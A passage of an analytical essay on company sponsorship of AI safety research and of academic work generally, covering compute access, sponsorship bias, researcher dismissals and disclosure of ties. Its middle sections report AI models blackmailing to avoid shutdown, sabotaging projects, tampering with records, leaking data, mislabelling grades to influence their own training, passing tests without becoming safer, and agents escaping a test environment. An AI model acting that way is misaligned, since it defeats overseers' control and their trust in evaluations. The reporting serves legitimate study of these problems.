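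Four GPUs may be an underestimate. Only about one paper in six stated how many GPUs it used, and when Hao and colleagues asked the researchers behind 140 papers, 46% had used more than their paper stated. Some of the difference comes from failed experiments, which students without a sponsor also have to pay for.

### Public computing in 2026

Public computing could reduce students' dependence on sponsors. The main American scheme is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a pilot in January 2024. It supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, according to Allen and Taufer. In September 2026, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded $35 million for an operations centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center, to make the resource permanent. According to NSF, the centre will coordinate the organisations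 that supply computing, run the portal where researchers find it, and train them to use it. The $35 million is therefore mainly for running the scheme rather than buying GPUs.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that the pilot's first six computing resources were equivalent to about 5,000 H100s. Divided equally among 900 teams, that would be five or six each, slightly fewer than the seven an Anthropic fellow could rent. This comparison is rough, because the teams didn't all need computing at once, the pilot gained other resources and it may not have had full use of the machines. Still, a student who wins a good public allocation could have about as much computing as a lab fellow. In Switzerland, a much smaller country, universities expected to share 10,000 H100s when Khandelwal and colleagues did their survey.

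A public scheme doesn't necessarily reach the students who most need an alternative to a sponsor. Allen and Taufer found that researchers at the most research-intensive American universities made up 71% of the users of national computing resources from 2014 to 2023 and used about three-quarters of the computing time. Students at these universities are also well placed to find company partners. Other funding has become harder to get. The National Science Foundation funded 19% of proposals in the 2025 financial year, down from 26%. A professor who has lost a grant may find it hard to refuse a company's offer of computing power.

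NAIRR isn't fully independent of companies either. It has more than 25 private partners, and GovExec (2026) names Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft among them. But a student who gets computing power through NAIRR doesn't need a company mentor to approve the project, and no single company pays for everything.

### Does computing steer the choice of topic?

If dependence on computing steers research, we would expect sponsored students to choose more expensive experiments than other students with similar interests. A student with four shared GPUs has good reason to pick a small model or a theoretical question. A student with $15,000 a month for computing has little reason to economise, and may gradually turn to questions that only a well-funded lab can answer.

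Nobody seems to have directly measured how joint doctorates affect access to computing power. The closest evidence comes from *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026), which collected 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language processing between 2020 and 2025. For the 5,357 with enough detail, it calculated the power of the largest set of GPUs that each paper reported. Papers with a company author reported 84.8% more computing power than other papers on the same topic, at the same conference and in the same year. Joint papers by companies and universities reported 56.8% more than all the rest, which include papers by companies alone, so the gap between joint papers and purely academic ones may be larger.

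This fits the prediction but falls well short of testing it. Chen and colleagues compared authors' employers and had no information on who sponsored the students. A joint paper might not involve a student, and a student using a company's cloud credits could appear on a purely academic paper. The cause could also run the other way, because someone who already wants to do an expensive experiment has a good reason to look for a company partner. The comparison is also within topics, so it can detect costlier methods but not a move from one topic to another.

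Hao and colleagues found no strong link between computing resources and whether researchers worked in a university or a company. The two studies conflict less than they appear to, partly because Hao and colleagues classified each paper by its senior author alone. A paper with a professor as senior author counted as academic even if its other authors worked at Google. They also found similar numbers of GPUs in both settings, but companies dominated the top end of total computing power. Companies may differ from universities more in the quality of their GPUs, and in a few very large projects, than in the number of GPUs used for a typical paper.

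Besiroglu and colleagues examined about 1.2 million publications in the 25 largest subfields of machine learning. Between 2012 and 2021, a 10% rise in the use of terms such as "GPU" and "large-scale" in a subfield's abstracts was associated with a 1.73% fall in the share of papers by university-only teams. Academics may have been avoiding expensive subjects, or companies may have hired the academics who worked on them. In either case, a student who wanted to stay in such a subfield would have found more of its researchers at companies.

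Researchers cite a lack of computing as a constraint less often than this argument would suggest. In a CSET survey of more than 400 AI researchers, respondents more often said that their choice of projects was limited by a lack of talent than by a lack of computing, and they more often rejected projects for lack of data. *Resource Democratization*, which appears to draw on the same survey, adds that academic and industry researchers differed little in this respect. These findings are good evidence that computing isn't the main constraint on AI research in general, but weaker evidence about students, who may never seriously consider a project they know their university can't afford, and so never reject it.

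A sponsor could test the effect of computing by giving some students a computing budget but no mentor, and others a mentor but only a small budget. If the first group moved to more expensive topics, computing would be responsible. If only the second group changed direction, the mentor would be the more likely cause. Lab fellowships provide both, so a fellow's choice of topic can't separate the effect of computing from that of mentoring.

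Much safety research is cheap enough to do without a sponsor, which is the strongest reply to the worry about steering. In the papers Hao and colleagues studied, open-weight models were the most common choice, ahead of commercial ones such as GPT. Median GPU use was lower in papers on security, a category that includes attacks on models and privacy, than in other papers, although the difference could have been due to chance. Even Anthropic's fellows do most of their work on models that anyone can use. Research that uses little computing power can also be influential. In Chen and colleagues' data for 2020 to 2023, the fifth of papers that used the most computing power accounted for at least 84% of the total computing power each year, but no more than 32% of the citations.

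Open-weight models leave students dependent on companies in another way, because the companies decide which models to release. Google released its language model BERT in 2018, and Besiroglu and colleagues found that the number of papers about BERT and related models at one leading conference more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. Releasing a model can therefore influence what researchers study without a sponsor having to ask. Students can now choose among models from several developers, which weakens any one company's influence, but none of these models can substitute for a closed model in a study of how that closed model came to behave as it does.

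## Research that criticises the sponsor's own models

A student with enough computing power to test a sponsor's model thoroughly may find a serious flaw in it. The sponsor might prefer a different result, and the student may depend on the sponsor for money, access or a future job. This is a conflict of interest, but *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) points out that people with such a conflict don't necessarily act on it. No one seems to have measured how often joint doctoral students or lab fellows act on theirs. The best figures on the effects of sponsorship come from medicine.

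### Sponsorship bias in medicine and nutrition

Thousands of medical trials test whether a product works, and most declare who paid. This makes sponsorship bias, the tendency of sponsored studies to favour the sponsor, fairly easy to measure. Andreas Lundh and colleagues measured it in Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review of 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

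Each risk ratio in the table is the share of sponsored studies with a given outcome divided by the share of other studies with that outcome, so 1 means no difference.

| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
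| Conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

If 50% of independent studies reached a favourable conclusion, we would expect about 67% of sponsored studies to do the same. Some of the difference seems to come from how the conclusions are worded, since those of sponsored studies matched their results less often.

The review's evidence on harms is much weaker. It comes from only four papers, and the true ratio could be anywhere from well below 1 to almost 3. AI safety research is mostly about harms, so the strongest medical evidence is on a somewhat different question.

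Lundh and colleagues also found that sponsored studies did about as well as others on the standard checks for bias, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who gets which treatment. A reviewer who relied on those checks would miss whatever made the sponsored studies' results more favourable. Part of the explanation may be innocent, because a company has good reason to pay for trials of products it expects to work.

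*Relationship between Funding Source and Conclusion among Nutrition-Related Scientific Articles* (Lesser, Ebbeling and colleagues, 2007) reviewed 206 articles on whether soft drinks, juice and milk are good or bad for people, a question closer to safety. The two researchers who classified the conclusions didn't know who had funded each article. None of the 16 experimental studies funded entirely by companies reached an unfavourable conclusion. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) counts seven unfavourable conclusions among the 19 experimental studies with no industry funding. If funding made no difference, there would be less than a 1% chance of all seven falling in that group.

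Across all types of article, the odds of a favourable rather than an unfavourable conclusion were 7.61 times as high with industry funding. If half of the independent articles were favourable, this would imply that 88% of the sponsored ones were, making a favourable conclusion about 1.8 times as likely. The confidence interval runs from 1.27 to 45.73, so the study is good evidence that a bias existed but leaves its size very uncertain.

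More recent figures suggest that the degree of company involvement could matter. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* includes 409 trials with at least some industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. Joint doctorates also mix company and outside support, so the difference is mildly encouraging, but 80% is still high. Successful trials probably attract more citations, which would raise both figures.

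### How a model test could favour its sponsor

According to Medical Xpress (2017), Lisa Bero, a co-author of the Cochrane review, and her colleagues say that a sponsor can influence how researchers frame the question, design the study, analyse the data, select results to report and "spin" the conclusions. A sponsor could also influence a test of an AI model in each of these ways.

One important design decision is which rival models to include. Suppose a sponsor's model gives dangerous answers to 12% of the test questions, while four rivals do so 4%, 9%, 18% and 25% of the time. In a paper on all five models, the sponsor's would rank third safest. If the researchers left out the two safest rivals, it would rank first, even though every number in the paper was correct.

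The choice of prompts can be just as important. Researchers who look for bad behaviour usually try a scenario, see what the model does and adjust the details. They tend to find the most faults in the model they spend the longest on, so a sponsor would benefit if its students spent longer on its rivals' models. Researchers could also test ten kinds of harmful behaviour and report only six.

Statistical thresholds give researchers more room for choice. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that Meta's researchers, studying whether its social networks might benefit well-being, accepted results with a p-value below 0.1. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least that large if there is no real effect.) Meta's collaborations with academics on possible harms to the 2020 American election used a stricter standard, which corrected for the number of outcomes tested. One of these studies estimated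 a 2.6% fall in votes for Donald Trump after people stopped using the platform. The p-value was 0.015, but the corrected figure was 0.076, so the researchers didn't count the result as significant, though it would have passed the test used for benefits. Correcting for many outcomes is good practice, but the problem is that the standard differed between benefits and harms.

The comparison with medicine fails in other ways. A drug company rarely rewards its scientists for showing that a drug is dangerous, whereas an AI company's safety team is supposed to find faults. A fellow who finds a striking one may get a well-known paper, a grateful mentor and a job. The company can also correct the fault in its next model and present the episode as progress, which a drug company can't do with a molecule it already sells.

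Lesser and colleagues argue that scientists' personal biases tend to cancel out over time, while financial interests keep pushing in the same direction. Personal biases may cancel out less in safety research, where many people have professional reasons to find alarming behaviour. A sponsor might then have little effect on how many faults students report, and more on which kinds. We would expect many papers about faults that the company can fix or wants to publicise, and fewer about its business decisions or harm to its current customers.

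### The blackmail study and Anthropic's response

The best-known case of lab fellows criticising their sponsor's models is the 2025 study of "agentic misalignment". Anthropic's fellows tested Claude and rival models in simulated companies. In the blackmail scenario, a model read emails showing that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4, then part of the company's most capable model family, resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time.

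Anthropic's fellows included Claude in the study, and the company published it and still uses it to advertise the fellowship. This conflicts with a simple version of sponsorship bias, which would predict that the fellows would leave Claude out or that the company would keep an unfavourable result quiet.

However, the result was also useful to Anthropic. Willison (2026) quotes a member of its alignment science team, who told the writer Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point was "to have something to describe to policymakers". This is one person's explanation, reported second-hand, and a result can be both useful to a company and true. Anthropic argues publicly that advanced AI is dangerous, so a frightening finding harms it less than it would harm a company that says its products are safe. Testing rivals' models was the right scientific choice, and it also made blackmail look like a problem for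 the whole industry. The study is therefore weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a finding that was bad for Claude alone.

In May 2026, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues reported in *Teaching Claude Why* what Anthropic had done about the problem. They concluded that Claude 4's safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, which didn't prepare Claude to act on its own with tools such as email. They compared several remedies on the older Claude Sonnet 4, using the average rate of misbehaviour on three tests.

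Training the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptation, in scenarios much like the tests, reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the assistant's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. But training on such scenarios did not improve results on separate audits, so the model could do well on the tests without becoming much safer in general. Kutasov and colleagues warn that this makes misalignment harder to detect.

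Training the model to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas achieved the same improvement with a twenty-eighth of the data, and the model also did better on a broader audit.

Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the original evaluation, never resorting to blackmail. The company trained only two released models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, on scenarios resembling the evaluation, so their scores are less impressive than those of later models. When researchers suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being in a test, its blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7%.

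This repair strongly supports letting fellows study their sponsor's models. Their criticism led Anthropic to change how it trains Claude, and an outside critic might have waited much longer for that change. But the company also designed the fix and measured how well it worked. Because an AI company can train a model to pass a published test, outsiders need new tests to find out whether the underlying fault is gone.

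### New faults in 2026

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) added some new tests, but these weren't fully independent of Anthropic either. Aengus Lynch, whose listed affiliation is Theorem, did the work as an Anthropic fellow. Of the other four authors, two were at Anthropic, one was at MATS (a training programme for safety researchers) and one was at the British government's AI Security Institute.

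The researchers put models in four kinds of fictional situation. In one, the model objected to a research project and could secretly sabotage it. In another, the model worked for a company founder who wanted to hide a payment to himself, and it could tamper with the records. In a third, the model received confidential evidence that an AI company had misreported a safety result, and it could leak that evidence to outsiders.

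In the remaining test, each model read transcripts in which Claude refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and had to label whether Claude had complied. The correct answer was always no, but the prompt included a warning that the developer would use that answer to train such refusals out of future models. The table gives the results for some of the models.

| Model | Secretly sabotaged the project | Tampered with records | Leaked information | Gave the wrong label |
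|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 20 runs | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 82% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 12% |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | 1 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 14% |

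Claude did far worse than its rivals at grading. When Lynch and colleagues reversed the warning, so that the wrong answer would lead to training that removed the refusals, Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74% to 3%. This is good evidence that the model was changing its labels to influence future training. The finding is awkward for Anthropic because AI companies increasingly use models to grade other models. It also shows that a perfect score on the blackmail test is little guide to a model's behaviour elsewhere.

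The comparisons between companies are less reliable. The grading test used topics that tend to draw strong moral objections from Claude, and Lynch and colleagues didn't look equally hard for topics that would do the same with other models, so the test was probably biased against the sponsor's own models. Lynch and colleagues developed the fraud scenario largely on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which should have made it effective at eliciting misconduct from those models. Opus 4.5 still tampered with records in only two of 20 runs, so Claude's good results there don't seem to come from a test designed in its favour.

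Twenty runs are also too few to rank the models on rare behaviour. Three leaks in 20 runs are consistent with a true rate of 5% to 36%, and zero leaks are consistent with a rate of up to 16%. Lynch and colleagues acknowledge this and have published the transcripts, so outsiders can check how they judged each run, but not whether they tried other scenarios and dropped them.

Anthropic also let the researchers publish a leak scenario that portrays the company unfavourably. In it, a fictional Anthropic released a model after its leaders dismissed evidence that the model was much easier to jailbreak than they had announced. Claude Opus 4.5 then encouraged a frightened employee to raise the matter with researchers at other companies. A sponsor that wanted to control every detail of its image would probably have asked for a different setting.

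### Disputes at Google and OpenAI

Two well-known disputes over critical research at AI companies ended with researchers losing their jobs. They were all employees, not students or lab fellows, so their cases are most relevant to industrial doctoral students, who may also be on the company's payroll.

Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, left the company in December 2020 after a disagreement over a paper on large language models. Google's search engine relied on one such model. The paper had six authors, four of them at Google, according to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020). They discussed the models' energy use, the difficulty of checing so much training text, the research that companies were neglecting in order to build the models, and the risk of people using them to deceive others.

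Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, gave the company's account in an email to staff. Platformer published it, along with an email by Gebru, in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. Dean wrote that Google received the paper a day before the conference deadline, although it required two weeks for review, and that the paper was submitted before reviewers responded. He said the reviewers then decided that it ignored too much relevant research, including work on making models more efficient and less biased. According to Dean, Gebru threatened to leave unless Google met several conditions, such as naming everyone consulted in the review, and the company accepted her resignation.

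Gebru wrote that she had told Google's public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it, and had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comments. Two months later, her manager's manager called her to a meeting and told her to retract the paper. At first she couldn't see the criticisms of it. She later learned that her manager could read them to her from a confidential document, but she couldn't find out who had written them. According to Fortune (2020), she told Bloomberg that she had offered to resign after a transition period if Google wouldn't address her concerns. Google ended her employment immediately and objected to an email she had sent to an internal mailing list.

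The two accounts of the timing are compatible, since Gebru could have warned the policy staff months earlier and still submitted the final paper late. Both sides also say she set conditions for staying. They disagree on whether Google applied its normal standards. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. MIT Technology Review found that the draft had 128 references and did mention some of the work on efficiency and bias. This suggests that Google treated the paper unusually, but it doesn't prove that the company wanted to suppress criticism of its products.

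Bak-Coleman and colleagues say that Google fired Gebru for refusing to retract published work. They omit Google's account, and the paper was still a conference submission at the time and was not published until 2021. The version that Bosten and Kleinberg cite has four named authors.

The case shows that a university co-author can protect a paper but not the company employees who worked on it. Emily Bender, a tenured professor at the University of Washington, could discuss the draft with journalists, but she asked them not to name the other authors, who might face repercussions. "I think this is underscoring the value of academic freedom," she said. An industrial doctoral student, who belongs to a university but has no tenure, would have been in a weaker position than Bender.

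OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni in October 2026. The company said an investigation had found "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, carried by ABC News, 2026). It called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say which information was involved.

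The three had already given their account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. They feared that communications about their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety at the company. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with the evaluator METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate a July incident in which its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into another company's servers. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details from the material he shared. He believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

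Nobody can judge this dispute properly without knowing what each researcher did and what the policies required. A company may genuinely need to protect security details, but it can also use a confidentiality rule against people it finds inconvenient. If three experienced researchers could misjudge the company's rules on sensitive information, or follow them and still lose their jobs, a second-year doctoral student with internal access might decide to say nothing.

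### Criticism that readers never see

Kirkham (2022) argues in *Industrial Limitations on Academic Freedom in Computer Science* that this kind of caution is a risk throughout the field. Technology companies influence who gets grants, supply data that researchers can't obtain elsewhere, sponsor conferences and provide some of the reviewers. They also offer doctoral students internships, often through their supervisors, and later employ many of the students. This influence can make researchers cautious even if a company never threatens them.

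Kirkham makes a plausible argument but doesn't measure the effect. Kirkham also says that other academics can discourage unwelcome research, so a student without a sponsor may still avoid criticising a professor's favourite theory. Self-censorship also depends on what a student expects the company to dislike. A fellow who has read the blackmail study could reasonably expect Anthropic to welcome another paper on Claude's misbehaviour, but might be much less confident about proposing a study of whether Anthropic had released a model too early.

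Counting critical papers doesn't show how much criticism is missing. Suppose the fellows at each of three companies together publish ten critical papers a year. At the first company, the fellows found ten faults and published them all. At the second, they found 25, but the company held back 15. At the third, they had 25 promising ideas but avoided 15 because they feared losing a job offer. The published record would look the same in all three cases, and readers couldn't tell from it whether a company had asked for the papers or only tolerated them.

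| What happened | What readers see | What would help to reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The sponsor allowed criticism it didn't want | A critical paper | Drafts and review comments, including any objections |
| The sponsor wanted the criticism | A critical paper | The mentor's original proposal and the reasons for funding it |
| The sponsor withheld criticism | A milder paper, or none | A list of all the studies begun, with early drafts |
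| The student never attempted it | Nothing | Confidential surveys, and research plans from before the sponsorship |

Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest registering studies with human participants before the research starts, which would give some idea of how much company research goes unpublished. AI companies could do the same for tests of their models. But companies could still run private trials first and register only the studies that looked promising, and a register wouldn't include projects that students were afraid to propose.

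In a survey, researchers could ask sponsored students whether they had dropped an idea because of how the sponsor might react. They would need to ask other students the same question about their professors and funders, since some self-censorship happens everywhere. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest comparing researchers' publications before and after they join a company. If people who had regularly criticised a company's models stopped once it began paying them, that would be suspicious, although they might just have changed subjects.

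Two companies, A and B, could also run an experiment in which they give their fellows equal time and access to look for faults in both companies' models, and agree in advance to publish everything. If each group found 10 serious faults in its own company's model and 20 in the other's, the results would conflict about which model had fewer faults. The most likely explanation would be that each group had searched its rival's model harder or judged it more severely. If both groups found fewer faults in A's model, it would probably be safer. The experiment would still miss any fault that neither group was willing to look for.

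## How common company ties are and how often they are disclosed

Comparing sponsored students with others requires knowing which students have ties to a company. Researchers have looked for such ties in the affiliations listed on papers, in funding acknowledgements, and in authors' careers. Most of these studies cover papers or professors rather than students, and all three methods can miss a joint doctorate.

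### Addresses, acknowledgements and careers

Authors usually list their affiliations, the institutions where they work or study, on the first page of a paper. Searching these for words such as "University" or "Google" is the way to measure company ties that takes the least work, because a computer program can sort thousands of them. The search finds people who publish as company staff but misses people whose only company tie is a grant. Hagendorff and Meding (2020) point out in *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* that it also misses researchers who belong to both a university and a company but list only one.

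Lab fellows are just as hard to find this way. A program would count Lynch and colleagues' 2026 study as company research only because it has Anthropic co-authors, since Lynch, the fellow, listed a different affiliation. The program would miss any paper that a fellow published alone under another affiliation.

The results also depend on how researchers classify institutions. Hagendorff and Meding listed Toronto's Vector Institute as a company, although *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) reports that governments provide most of its money. *Analyzing the impact of companies on AI research based on publications* (Färber and Tampakis, 2023) compared companies with institutions that can award degrees. A public research body such as Inria, which jointly supervised Pierre Fernandez's thesis with Meta, might fall into neither group.

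Acknowledgements can reveal company funding for a paper that lists only university addresses, but authors sometimes forget to mention a funder and may not think of free computing or data as funding. Employees rarely thank their employer for their salary. A French student on a CIFRE doctorate who thanked only ANRT, the association that pays the subsidy, would appear to have public funding even though a company was paying their wages.

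The slowest method is to check each author's personal history in CVs, lists of grant winners and earlier papers. This can turn up internships, scholarships and old jobs that a paper would not usually mention. It works only for people who put this information online, and someone has to decide when a tie is too old to matter. Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021), in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, automated part of this by reconstructing the careers of almost 1.2 million researchers from the addresses on 786,118 AI papers. Their method can detect a move from a university to a company, but not an internship that didn't lead to a paper.

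### How to count one paper

Suppose a doctoral student with both a company and a university affiliation writes a paper with a professor and two company researchers. Some studies count it as a company paper because it has at least one company author. Others use fractional counting, which credits each institution with a share of the paper equal to its share of the authors.

| Counting rule | Company papers |
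|---|---|
| Any company author is enough | 1 |
| All the authors must be from companies | 0 |
| Fractional, with the student assigned to the university | 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5 |
| Fractional, with the student assigned to the company | 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75 |
| Fractional, with the student split equally | 2.5 ÷ 4 = 0.625 |

For 100 papers like this one, fractional counting would credit companies with 50 to 75, depending only on how the program treats the students' addresses.

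None of these rules can identify a joint doctorate. If an ordinary student had written the same paper with the two company researchers, the paper would still count as 1 under the first rule and 0.5 under fractional counting. If the joint student wrote a paper with only the professor and gave only the university address, that paper would count as zero under every rule, even if the company were still paying the student's salary.

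Few authors list both a university and a company address. Bosten and Kleinberg cite a study of 22 million scientific articles in which, among authors with more than one affiliation, fewer than 5% in any discipline listed both. People with both ties may be rare, or many of them may leave one address out, and addresses alone aren't enough to tell which.

### Company authors in language research

Bosten and Kleinberg collected 58,687 natural language processing papers published between 2000 and 2024 in the field's main conferences, workshops and journals. They searched the affiliations for company names and abbreviations such as "Ltd" and "GmbH". They found that 27.65% of the papers had at least one author with a company affiliation. The share stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018, peaked at 36% in 2022 and was still more than a third in 2024.

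A quarter of the papers had both company authors and authors from elsewhere, and only 2.68% had company authors alone, so about nine in ten company papers were mixed. Many papers by joint doctoral students are probably in that quarter, along with papers from every other kind of collaboration.

Bosten and Kleinberg use a strict definition that treats every paper with a company author as having a conflict of interest. This mostly captures ties that are already visible. Readers can see from a Google address that an author works at Google, but not whether the university authors have company grants. When Bosten and Kleinberg wrote, the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the field's main venues, did not require authors to declare conflicts of interest. A professor with a company grant and a student with a company scholarship could publish there under university addresses without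 disclosing either tie.

The measured share of papers with company authors depends heavily on which companies are counted. Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues (2023), in *The Elephant in the Room*, examined 78,187 papers from the same archive and found a company author on only 14% of those from 2022, compared with Bosten and Kleinberg's 36%. They searched only for the 100 largest listed technology companies, which left out private ones such as OpenAI. They also covered more venues, but the shorter list of companies probably explains much of the difference.

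Companies don't appear to lead most joint papers. In *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, Yamauchi and Katsurai (2025) found that 1,919 of 20,549 papers (about 9%) from two general AI conferences between 2010 and 2023 were joint. For most of that period, around 80% of the joint papers had an academic first author, who in AI usually does most of the writing. This is mildly reassuring about who controls the work, but the first author is often a student, and a joint doctoral student who gave a university address would count as academic.

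Yamauchi and Katsurai also trained a language model to use abstracts to distinguish joint papers from those with no company author. Given equal numbers of each, it was right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so any differences in the abstracts' content were too subtle for it to detect reliably. A sponsor's influence on which experiments to run, or which results to leave out, might not appear in an abstract.

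### Company money in the acknowledgements

Hagendorff and Meding examined 10,807 papers from three leading machine learning conferences held between 2015 and 2019. About 15 to 20% of the papers with only academic addresses named a company in their acknowledgements. This is an imprecise measure of funding, because thanking a Google engineer for advice would count as much as thanking Google for a grant. Only three of the more than 10,000 papers contained an explicit conflict-of-interest statement. One of the conferences, NeurIPS, began requiring authors to disclose financial conflicts in 2020, after the period studied.

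*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of acknowledgements. It uses funding records for about 49,800 papers at ten AI conferences from 1998 to 2022. It counts any funder that is neither public nor non-profit as a company, not just the technology giants. The share of papers with company funding rose from under 2% in 2015 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. The fall doesn't necessarily mean companies became less involved, since they may have started publishing elsewhere.

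In their main comparisons, which cover 2018 to 2022, company-funded papers had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with only public or non-profit funding and 10 for papers with no recorded funder. Färber and Tampakis also found that papers with company authors received more citations than other AI papers. But they describe a study of 15,000 conference articles from 2004 to 2016 that found no significant citation advantage, so the gap may be fairly new.

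The gap may have causes other than company money. Companies may fund researchers who are already successful, and their papers often introduce software that other people use and cite. Gnewuch and Ruas also report a correlation of only 0.133 between funding type and citations. This normally means that one accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the other, but they give the figure as 13.3%, apparently because they didn't square the correlation.

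They also report that 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of unfunded ones, but the medians are a better guide. These percentages are each group's h-index divided by its number of papers. A group has an h-index of *h* if *h* of its papers have at least *h* citations each, so company-funded papers needed 570 citations to count as highly cited, while those with other funding needed 893. The threshold tends to be higher for larger groups, and there were five times as many papers with other funding as company-funded ones.

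The title's claim of "greater insularity" also needs care. Gnewuch and Ruas measured how strongly company-funded papers favoured one another in their citations:

excess = share of company-funded papers' citations that go to company-funded papers − average of that share across all three groups

Company-funded papers cited one another at a rate two percentage points above the average rate at which all three groups cited them. For example, if company-funded papers gave 15% of their citations to one another and the other two groups each gave them 12%, the average would be 13% and the excess two points. Papers with other funding and papers with no funding favoured their own groups even more, so company-funded papers were the least insular of the three groups on this measure.

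The study is also limited because its database didn't include NeurIPS and one person classified the main funders. A paper by company employees that listed no funder would also count as unfunded, even though their employer had paid for the work. Some papers in the comparison group may therefore have closer company ties than those in the company-funded group.

### What professors' CVs reveal

For *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla checked whether 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto had ever received a grant or award from any of 14 technology companies. They then widened the search to include company funding during a professor's doctorate or postdoctoral work, and any company job, internship or consultancy. They did the same for the 49 professors with at least one recent paper on the ethics of AI.

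| | Professors with a tie | Share of those with enough information | Share of the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All professors: direct funding | 77 | 52% | 29% |
| All professors: any financial tie | 125 | 84% | 47% |
| AI ethics: direct funding | 19 | 58% | 39% |
| AI ethics: any financial tie | 32 | 97% | 65% |

The 97% figure leaves out 16 of the 49 ethics professors, whose websites didn't give enough information. The true share could be anywhere from 65% to 98%. The higher percentages in the table are probably too high, because a single line about a Google award is enough to establish a tie, whereas ruling one out takes a fairly complete CV. The lower percentages are probably too low, because they count everyone without enough information as having no tie.

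The broad measure also combines very different relationships. A professor who spent one summer at Microsoft 15 years ago counts the same as one whose laboratory depends on Google. Abdalla and Abdalla think repeated contact with companies can influence people without their noticing, though they don't claim that an old scholarship consciously biases a professor's views ten years later. Such unnoticed influence is plausible, but counting ties can't test for it.

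### Undisclosed ties in social media research

In 2025, Bak-Coleman and colleagues warned that companies could steer research towards users' behaviour and away from product design. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) then measured company ties across 295 articles by 1,210 authors in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals.

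They looked for authors who had worked for Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, received funding from them, or collaborated with their employees. They used a database of publications and the companies' announcements of grants and fellowships, and checked every funding and employment tie by hand. A tie counted only if it fell within the journal's disclosure period, which was three years for *Nature*, four for *PNAS* and five for *Science*.

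| How the tie could be found | Share of the 295 articles |
|---|---|
| An author gave a company address | 8% |
| The article mentioned a tie somewhere, including in an address | 20% |
| The researchers' wider search found a tie | 49% |

The headline in *Science*, which UC Irvine's *Nearly one-third of social media research has undisclosed ties to industry* (2026) reproduces, is based on the gap between 20% and 49%. Of the 227 articles whose authors explicitly declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie. Bak-Coleman told *Science* that journals should audit the social media research they have published and correct the record where authors broke the rules, according to Berkman Klein Center's *Nearly one-third of social media research has undisclosed ties to industry* (2026).

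An author may leave a tie undisclosed without meaning to hide it. Past collaboration was the most common kind of tie, and an author might not think to declare a paper written with a Microsoft employee three years earlier, especially if the new article was about Facebook. Bak-Coleman and colleagues would count that as an undisclosed tie, reasoning that findings about one platform can affect all the companies. Readers who care mainly about money would want a narrower count.

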